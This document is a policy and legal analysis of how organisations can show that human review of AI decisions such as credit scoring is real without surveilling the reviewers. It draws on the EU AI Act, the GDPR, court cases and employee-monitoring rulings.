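# Verifying human oversight of AI without building a surveillance system

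## Why evidence of human oversight is data about workers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system's outputs with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies rely on it where a wrong output could deprive someone of a loan, a diagnosis, a job or a benefit. Laws increasingly require it, including the European Union's AI Act, and regulators ask for evidence that it works. Oversight depends on the judgement of particular employees, so the most obvious evidence of it (who approved which case, how long they looked, how often they disagreed) is also a record of how those employees do their jobs. An organisation trying to prove that its oversight is real can end up with a system for watching its staff, and privacy and labour law restrict such systems.

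For example, when a customer applies for a loan, software may estimate how likely the customer is to repay and recommend granting or refusing it. An employee, here called a reviewer, then opens the file, compares the recommendation with the documents, and confirms or changes it. If the software has misread a payslip, the reviewer is supposed to notice.

In an invented example, a lender employs 25 such reviewers. Its AI system makes 6,000 credit recommendations a month, or 240 per reviewer, and 5% of the recommendations (300) are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each reviewer sees 12 wrong recommendations and 228 sound ones a month, and nothing on the screen shows which are wrong.

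### Forms of oversight

Approving each decision before it takes effect, called having a "human in the loop", is only one way to oversee a system. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a list of oversight methods by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. With a "human on the loop", the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. At the lender, this person would watch the flow of automatic decisions and could halt it when refusals suddenly climb. People can also examine outputs afterwards, for instance when a refused applicant complains, and an auditor can check whether each decision in a sample of last month's closed files was right.

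Many organisations need more than one layer of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue for at least three: people who correct single outputs in real time, developers who look for patterns over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. A person reviewing a single output cannot see that the model has been drifting over several weeks.

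The forms of oversight leave very different records. Case-by-case approval produces a dated entry for every reviewer and every file. An audit mostly produces findings about files. Monitoring a running system is the hardest to document, because someone who watches attentively and rightly does nothing leaves the same log as someone who has stopped paying attention.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

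*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that the overseeing person has to meet for oversight to be effective.

One requirement is causal power, meaning that the person can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that everyone in the workplace ignores by default. Another requirement is epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and pick an action that reduces it. A reviewer who sees a credit score but no payslip lacks this access.

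Self-control, the next condition, means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Some jobs make sustained attention nearly impossible. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose only task was to monitor the car, was watching a television show on her phone. The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the person has to want to reduce the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts the same four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and describes fitting intentions as a commitment to address risks while considering everyone affected.

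Sterz and colleagues add that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who lacked any one of these cannot fairly be blamed for a missed error, but a manager who sees only the error in a log may blame them anyway. People seem to notice when such conditions are missing. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight of a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and felt a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

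### How oversight fails with a person still in place

The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

Psychology explains only part of the problem. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research has concentrated on such cognitive limits and neglected how policy, organisation, professional role and technology affect what frontline staff can do. Two public-sector cases support this argument. They are more useful here because neither depended on machine learning, so what went wrong cannot be blamed on an opaque model.

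In 2015, Australia began a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It used a method called income averaging to compare the income people had reported with tax office data, and issued debt notices where the two did not match. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

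Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS writes that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, because employees had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system but management directed them to prioritize throughput. That probably overstates their power. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) notes that anonymous public servants described feeling silenced when they voiced concerns, and that some left the public service. Careful checking of individual notices would also have had limited effect. The method itself was unlawful, so an employee who faithfully checked that a notice followed it would have approved an unlawful debt. Preventing that required someone with the power to stop the scheme.

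In Poland, public employment offices used a scoring program from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. The lowest group, about a third of the unemployed in the early years, lost access to most forms of help and had no right of appeal. Counsellors interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could change the program's classification. According to ministry figures reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), counsellors changed only 0.58% of classifications, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Corrections were also below 4% in later figures.

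Counsellors had little time for each case. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and by December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. Their authority to override the program was also doubtful. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and that counsellors lacked training and clear guidance on when to override. In their later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found staff who were reluctant to contradict the algorithm openly even though they were critical of it.

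Some counsellors worked around it. The list of reasons why a person might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so they chose something close, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions", and that choice was used to calculate the score. Their judgement was shaping outcomes, for better or worse, but a count of overrides would not include it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

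Organisations that say they have human oversight may mean that a human was present, that a human could intervene, or that human review improved the outcomes. These claims are easy to confuse. Robodebt and the Polish program both had a human present, but the people affected could not tell from this whether anyone would catch a mistake.

It is easy to document that a reviewer was present. The lender needs a sign-off on each of the 6,000 files and a staff list showing that the signer was a trained reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that such a recorded review may be poor evidence that the organisation could detect or stop anything. They call oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. Rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without real review, still produces a complete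 set of sign-offs.

To show that a human could intervene, the lender has to work through Sterz and colleagues' conditions. An inspector can check many of these by examining the workplace rather than the worker. The inspector can test whether a changed recommendation takes effect, look at what the reviewer's screen displays, divide the caseload by the hours available, and read the bonus scheme. But the Polish program would have passed much of that inspection on paper, since the override option existed and worked. Its weakness showed in counsellors' behaviour and the consequences they faced for it. So the lender comes under pressure to look also at how long reviewers spend on files, how often they disagree with the system, and whether managers reverse their decisions.

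The claim that review improved outcomes is the one most people have in mind when they hear the word "oversight". Gaube and colleagues build it into their definition, under which effectiveness is a matter of how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a stricter test than Sterz and colleagues' conditions, which describe a person in a position to succeed. In the lender's case the arithmetic is short. Let *c* be the number of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct in a month, out of 300, and *w* the number of sound ones that they spoil, out of 5,700. The number of wrong decisions that leave the building is then

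300 − *c* + *w*

and review has reduced the number of errors only if *c* is larger than *w*. (The formula counts every error as equally serious, which a refused applicant might dispute.) Gaube and colleagues also describe a more demanding standard, synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone. To test for that, the lender would need to know how its reviewers decide without the AI system.

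We cannot assume that *w* is small. The EDPS describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation can make the decision better or worse, and the override looks the same in the log either way.

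Finding *c* and *w* requires establishing which recommendations were wrong and what a reviewer did with each one. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, and the rates at which they override or escalate. Each of these measures a reviewer's work, and review software normally logs which account handled each file, so the data identifies the reviewer.

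Each stronger claim therefore seems to require a closer look at the reviewers, although the lender's claim is about its oversight as a whole, and *c* and *w* are totals for 25 people, with no names in the formula. But a total can hide one reviewer who approves everything, and a lender has legitimate reasons to want to know about that, starting with the effect on applicants in that reviewer's queue. The rest of the problem depends on how much individual detail the evidence needs.

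### When measurement becomes surveillance

Measuring work is not in itself surveillance. A lender that re-examines a sample of closed files each quarter and publishes one figure for the whole department is checking its process, and few reviewers would object. Five features make this kind of checking more like surveillance, and they matter more together than separately.

Five features can turn evidence of human oversight into surveillance of the reviewers. The evidence may be identifiable, because a figure belongs to a named person or to a group so small that colleagues can guess who it describes. It may be continuous. A periodic sample leaves most of a working day unobserved, whereas telemetry, the data that software records automatically about its own use, can cover every file, click and pause. It may be secret, so that reviewers do not know what the employer collects or who reads it. The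 employer may reuse data gathered to prove something to a regulator in an appraisal or a dismissal. Finally, reviewers may have had no say, so that the employer alone decided what to count and what the counts mean.

An employer can avoid one of these and still do harm with the others. The Polish software logged changes openly. When a counsellor went to change a classification, a warning highlighted in green reminded them that the system registered all such changes. The counsellor also had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The ministry had designed the scoring without consulting trade unions or employers' organisations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say counsellors so rarely changed classifications partly because the written justification took time and could bring ministerial control.

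Accepting the program's classification required no explanation, so the logging made disagreement, which oversight depends on, slower and more conspicuous. If the invented lender asked for written reasons only when a reviewer changed a recommendation, its 25 reviewers would have the same incentive to accept the 300 wrong ones.

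## What regulators and courts ask organisations to show

How closely a lender has to watch its reviewers depends partly on what the law requires it to prove. In Europe, the laws that matter most are the EU AI Act and data protection law. The AI Act sets rules for building and overseeing high-risk AI systems, much as product-safety law does for machinery. Data protection law gives people rights against important decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act's rules on oversight are more detailed, but they do not apply yet, so a dispute today over whether human review was real is more likely to arise under data protection law.

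### The duties in the EU AI Act

A system counts as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and credit scoring of individuals. Systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, also count as high-risk, under Annex I. The invented lender's system falls under Annex III.

The EU AI Act's oversight duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The regulation's preamble attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex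 III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

Article 14 concerns how the system is designed, so it applies mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

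Most of the evidence for this concerns software and documents. The lender's provider could supply instructions that describe known weaknesses, and demonstrate that a reviewer's change takes effect and that the stop procedure works. Awareness of automation bias is harder to document because it is a state of mind. Warnings and training slides show that someone told the reviewers about the problem, but not that a reviewer is still alert at the two-hundredth file of the month.

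Deployers' main duties are in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies tend to assume an organisational chart is enough. The association wants to see a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Naming the reviewer shows who is responsible without requiring a file on how well that person performs.

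Support depends partly on working conditions. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that the deployer controls how much time reviewers get and how managers measure productivity, so the provider's documentation cannot show whether oversight works. The lender can document the time available from staffing and workload figures, without timing the review of each file.

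Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the AI system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The monitoring concerns the system, although the lender may learn from reviewers' corrections that something is wrong. A bank subject to governance rules under EU financial services law fulfils this monitoring duty by complying with those rules, but it still has a separate duty to assign competent reviewers.

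Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For the lender, six months covers 36,000 recommendations. A bank keeps the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 27 also requires certain deployers, including those that score individuals' credit, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. They must include a description of how they will carry out human oversight.

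The general rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation. An override could be a relevant event, since a sudden run of overrides may reveal a fault. But the general rule does not require logging the reviewer's name.

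Different rules apply to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a camera with a database. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum uses where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified the result, along with the period of use, the database searched and the input that produced the match. This rule on naming reviewers applies only to these systems, so the lender cannot cite it as a reason to record who decided a loan, though it may have other good reasons.

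### When human involvement counts under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the lender. Its Article 22 prohibits, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises them. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include a right to obtain human intervention afterwards.

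If a person genuinely takes part in a decision before it takes effect, the prohibition does not apply, so the quality of the review determines which rules the lender has to follow. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider information beyond the machine's output (Levitina, 2024, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*). The guidelines also tell organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far humans take part and at what stage. The assessment describes the process, so the lender could write it without statistics about named reviewers.

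Levitina also identifies an incentive to exaggerate the human role. An organisation that classifies its decisions as human may decide it need not tell people about the automation. Applicants who don't know that a machine recommended rejecting them are unlikely to ask whether the reviewer did more than sign the decision.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a separate legislative package, also called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' negotiators then appeared to drop the change to the article's structure from a draft compromise, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Negotiations continued, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) was on the agenda for a meeting on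 27 May. The proposal will not affect the lender unless it becomes law, and the amendments to the AI Act did not alter Article 22.

### What courts have accepted as proof

The EU Court of Justice considered credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

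The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with low scores. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

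The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but its judgment weakens the argument that a later human signature is enough. If the invented lender bought its recommendations from an agency and almost always refused applicants with low scores, having an employee confirm each refusal would not necessarily take the scores outside Article 22. SCHUFA relied on evidence of a pattern connecting scores with outcomes, and a lender can establish such a pattern without separating decisions by reviewer.

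The Amsterdam courts examined human involvement more directly, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company said that specialist staff investigated the flags and that two employees had to agree before it dismissed a driver. In 2021 the district court accepted this and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

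The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side before they were dismissed. Uber's procedure had two reviewers, which would look adequate on many compliance forms, but this did not decide the case because the company could not show that they had made a real assessment.

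In its Ola ruling on the same day, the court required the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers. The district court had already found in 2021 that Ola made certain deductions from drivers' pay without human involvement. The Uber and Ola cases depend on their particular facts and do not give other courts a fixed list of acceptable evidence. The lender could usefully prepare proof of its reviewers' training and a file showing what the reviewer considered in the contested case, since a chart of that reviewer's average speed would not answer the Court of Appeal's question.

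The drivers were also workers complaining about decisions software had made about them. A lender that automatically scored its reviewers and dismissed those with low scores could face the same claim from its staff.

### The United Kingdom and the American states

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. Under the statute, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour).

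The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. It kept the earlier guidance available pending the final version, which Hogan Lovells (2026) expected in the summer. Lawyers describe the test in similar terms. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts real discretion with rubber-stamping. The lender therefore could not satisfy the test by reviewing only the refusals that applicants later challenge, although it may have to offer such a review as a safeguard.

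The ICO contacted more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings support asking for more than a written policy, but they do not show which measurement would have exposed the problem.

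The United States has no single equivalent. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology require businesses that already use it for significant decisions to comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a human who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. Lending counts as a significant decision, but California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

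Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as enacted, let people appeal certain adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and have continued to revisit its content, so a lender there cannot safely rely on the 2024 wording. The California rule and the original Colorado appeal, like the British test, concern what a human can do about a decision, and neither prescribes a performance score for that human.

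### A privacy authority's list of measurements

The most detailed official list of possible evidence is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. EU institutions can use its forty or so items to assess their own oversight. Surprisingly many of the items involve measuring what reviewers do, given that the EDPS is a privacy authority.

| What the EDPS suggests measuring | Purpose in the checklist | What it could mean at the lender |
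|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate and override frequency | Indicators that managers review periodically | The share of the 300 wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the share of all 6,000 that they change |
| Average reaction time | Assessing the design of the interface | How long reviewers take to respond, averaged over the team |
| Accuracy and speed when someone injects an anomaly | Maintaining attention | Results for each exercise with deliberately wrong recommendations |
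| Agreement between people reviewing the same case | Checking high-stakes decisions | How often two reviewers independently reach the same result |
| A sample of decision logs, for example 10% | Auditing | 600 files a month, about 30 of them with a wrong recommendation |

The EDPS also wants institutions to record and analyse every override and to test periodically how operators decide without the automated system. It recommends regularly inserting intentional errors ("injected anomalies") to test whether operators notice them, where this will not harm anyone or impair operators' performance.

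These recommendations require data about work, but most of the results can be group figures. The EDPS lists reaction time under interface design, where an average can show that a screen slows intervention. Identifying the slowest employee would serve a different purpose. For each anomaly exercise, the EDPS asks for the accuracy and speed of "operator response" but doesn't specify whether the institution should keep a separate result for each operator. A lender could read this as permission to score individuals, or it could equally calculate one result for all 25 reviewers.

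Other items on the checklist cover the conditions operators need. Each shift should have a maximum workload. Operators should have no other tasks while overseeing a system, and should get cool-down periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. They should be able to stop the whole system without reprisal. When something fails, the institution should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat, and it should review its oversight procedure whenever it updates the system. An inspector can check most of this from schedules, procedures and incident reports.

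Some items concern the people affected by decisions. Applicants should have an accessible way to appeal, and the institution should use their feedback to improve the system. For a lender, successful appeals would provide evidence about its oversight from outside the review team, but only from applicants who knew enough to complain.

The EDPS says it did not design the checklist as a formal compliance assessment tool. It also does not settle where the law requires human oversight. Neither ticking every item nor leaving one blank would therefore by itself establish whether an organisation complies with the AI Act. The lender is also outside the checklist's intended audience, although DLA Piper considers the list useful for private companies.

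The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not be in production until it is fixed. It gives no number for "frequent". The lender ought to ask whether the provider can reduce the 300 errors a month before measuring how well reviewers cope with them.

### Checklists, experiments and unfinished standards

A regulator could accept a completed checklist as evidence of human oversight or require a test of whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) presents these as the two ends of a range. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that there is a stop button or that reviewers have had training on automation bias. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but an organisation can pass without its reviewers catching any errors. It is also hard to know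 when the checklist is complete, because one can always add another requirement about skills, working hours or the frequency of checks.

In an empirical test, researchers check whether people overseeing a system for a set period detect bad outputs and correct them accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance to find which type of explanation helps reviewers most. These tests give direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they cost more and need expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and a new version of the AI system or a change of staff may require a new test.

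Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as a correct outcome remains difficult with either approach. Definitions of fairness can conflict, so someone must decide which outputs count as unfair before testing for them. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can justify its choices afterwards.

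The comparison focuses on cost and validity and leaves out the reviewers' privacy. Including privacy strengthens the case for a short experiment, despite its cost. The lender could learn more about the errors its reviewers catch from a two-week test with an agreed purpose than from a year of recorded clicks, and it would collect far less data about the reviewers. A checklist is still the sensible way to establish whether the override button works.

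A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends both training and written governance procedures and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, the system proposes an amount of public aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the mistake and enter the correct range. The provider should make the mode available only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one. The deployer can use the mode before launch and in training.

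This is stricter than the EDPS checklist, which permits injections wherever they cause no harm. AESIA also recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the human finally did. With both recorded for each file, the lender can count how many recommendations its reviewers changed, without recording how long anyone looked at the screen.

The guide refers to a future European standard, prEN 18229-1, which at the time was meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission accepts it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

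The European standards bodies have since limited that standard to logging in their May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft includes a section on protecting logs and privacy. Like Article 12, it places the recording of "natural persons involved in review" under remote biometric identification. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October.

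The oversight draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, so its drafters evidently thought a warning was not enough. It also distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. But BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, describes its main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A lender that buys a system will probably first encounter the standard in its provider's documentation.

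To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed delayed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then be held over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that a related standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider manages quality, so following it would not show that the lender's reviewers catch errors.

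### No general duty to score each reviewer

The rules above sometimes require an organisation to identify a reviewer. The lender must know whom it has assigned to oversight, and in a lawsuit it may have to show who considered the applicant's file and with what authority. It doesn't have to keep a running score for the reviewer to do either.

Levitina observes that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for human decision-making. She argues that impact assessments should go beyond current law and include a performance review of the people who intervene, because a careless or prejudiced reviewer can harm an applicant even when the procedure is sound. This concern is serious, but her proposal does not require recording every click, since an organisation could assess competence periodically or investigate a specific problem.

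No general rule in the AI Act, the GDPR, the British legislation or California's regulations requires organisations to score individual reviewers continuously. Rules for particular sectors may be stricter, and a lender may have its own reasons to examine one employee's work. But if it wants to track all 25 reviewers' speed and override rates throughout the month, it needs a justification separate from the AI Act, under the privacy and labour law that protects the reviewers.

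## What the law allows an employer to record about reviewers

A log entry showing that a particular reviewer approved a file at 10:42 on Tuesday is personal data about both the reviewer and the applicant. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. A log that uses staff numbers instead of names is therefore still covered if someone at the lender can match the numbers to people. The lender has duties under the GDPR to its 25 reviewers as well as to its loan applicants.

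The GDPR allows monitoring at work, but the employer has to justify each kind of data it collects. A reason that justifies recording decisions may not justify recording keystrokes.

### The tests in the GDPR

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5, an employer must have specified, explicit and legitimate purposes before it collects personal data, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. "Finding out whether our review catches wrong recommendations" is specific enough to judge a scheme against, but "quality management" probably is not, since almost any use would fit. Suppose the lender times reviews to learn whether 240 files a month is a manageable load, and a manager later uses the times to pick candidates for dismissal. The lender would have to justify the dismissals separately, and reviewers who had been told only about the workload study would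 have good grounds to object.

Article 5 also requires data minimisation, which means data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. A scheme that records too little to be adequate intrudes on people without achieving its purpose. The employer must be able to demonstrate compliance, so it cannot wait for a reviewer to prove that less data would have been enough.

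The employer then needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because people must give it freely, and a reviewer who depends on the lender for a salary cannot easily refuse. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and the European data protection authorities consider it problematic for most processing at work. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time. If three of the 25 reviewers did so, the lender would lose 720 of the 6,000 files in its evidence, and it could not assume those files were typical.

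A legal obligation is a stronger basis, but it covers only what the obligation requires. The AI Act does not require a record of how fast each reviewer works, so the lender would probably have to justify such a record by its legitimate interests and weigh them against the reviewers' interests and rights. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so an employment office that wanted to time its counsellors would need support in legislation.

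Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the employer describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out how it will deal with the risks. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities give the systematic monitoring of employees' workstations as an example that probably needs an assessment. The lender may already be writing one about its credit system to protect applicants, and could easily forget that the system also processes the reviewers' data.

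Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must include measures to protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly regarding transparency and monitoring systems at work. The same dashboard may therefore be lawful in one country but not in another. Pape's briefing for the European Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act*, notes that the GDPR leaves room for interpretation on whether and under what conditions employers may use certain forms of monitoring. Much of the detail comes from a few court cases.

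### Bărbulescu and the limits of giving notice

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a Romanian company, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for several days, found private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using company equipment for personal purposes. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

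In September 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated an employee's right to respect for his private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. His claim was against Romania rather than his employer, so the judges examined how well the Romanian courts had protected him. According to the Council of Europe's *ECHR*, a summary of the judgment, those courts had not established whether he knew in advance that his employer might monitor his messages, what specific reasons justified the monitoring, or whether the employer could have used less intrusive measures.

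Woods (2017), a professor of internet law, lists the points that the Grand Chamber expects national courts to examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance
- how far the monitoring went and how intrusive it was, with a distinction between the flow of communications and their content
- what justified it
- whether less intrusive methods existed
- what consequences it had for the employee
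- whether there were adequate safeguards

After this judgment, telling staff about monitoring in a handbook paragraph is not enough, though many employers treat it as sufficient. Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) stresses that monitoring must also be proportionate, even when the employer has a lawful policy and gives prior notice.

A reviewer's decision on a loan is less private than a message to a fiancée, so the lender has more freedom than Bărbulescu's employer did. The distinction between flow and content is still useful, because a count of closed files resembles data about flow, while a recording of the reviewer's whole screen captures content, including any private message that appears there.

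### The Amazon warehouse case

The closest precedent for timing reviewers comes from warehouses. Workers at Amazon France Logistique carry scanners that record each item they handle. The company used the scans to calculate indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. Supervisors could see the time of each scan, the number of items in the last hour and any interruptions. The company monitored 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

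On 27 December 2023, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the authority accepted that Amazon could use scanners to run its warehouses but considered three indicators illegal. The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more, and the third indicator recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every pause.

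The CNIL also found that Amazon kept too much data for too long, because it stored all the indicators for every worker for 31 days. Supervisors could help a struggling worker using real-time data and a selection of aggregated figures, such as weekly ones. For appraisals and training, the CNIL also suggested weekly statistics "per employee", so its less intrusive alternative was less detailed but still described individuals.

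Amazon said the indicators supported its employees and customers, and that its systems let it move people between teams when orders peak. It appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025 the court held that all three indicators were within what the company's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy working conditions. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that the court upheld the finding on 31-day retention and cut the fine to €15 million.

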